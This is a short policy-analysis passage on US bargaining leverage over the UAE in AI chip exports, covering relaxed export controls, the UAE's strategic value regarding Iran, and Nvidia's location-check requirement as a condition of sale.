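Washington has given up much of its legal leverage in the UAE, even though Gulf buyers' lack of alternatives should put it in a strong bargaining position. Just Security found it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls in July. Washington also needs the UAE for other reasons. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the country was playing a growing part in American strategy toward Iran. An administration that wanted Emirati help in a war might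 be reluctant to threaten the UAE's chip supply in a dispute over where OpenAI kept its encryption keys.

Washington would find it hard to negotiate special hardware terms with every other country that wants American chips. IFP notes that the UAE deals took a year of intensive high-level work, and doubts that the government could repeat this across dozens of markets. Nvidia's new requirement shows that a chip maker can instead make a feature a condition of sale in many countries at once, without a treaty or a new export rule. But Nvidia can drop the requirement at any time, and it has chosen to require location checks rather than enclaves.
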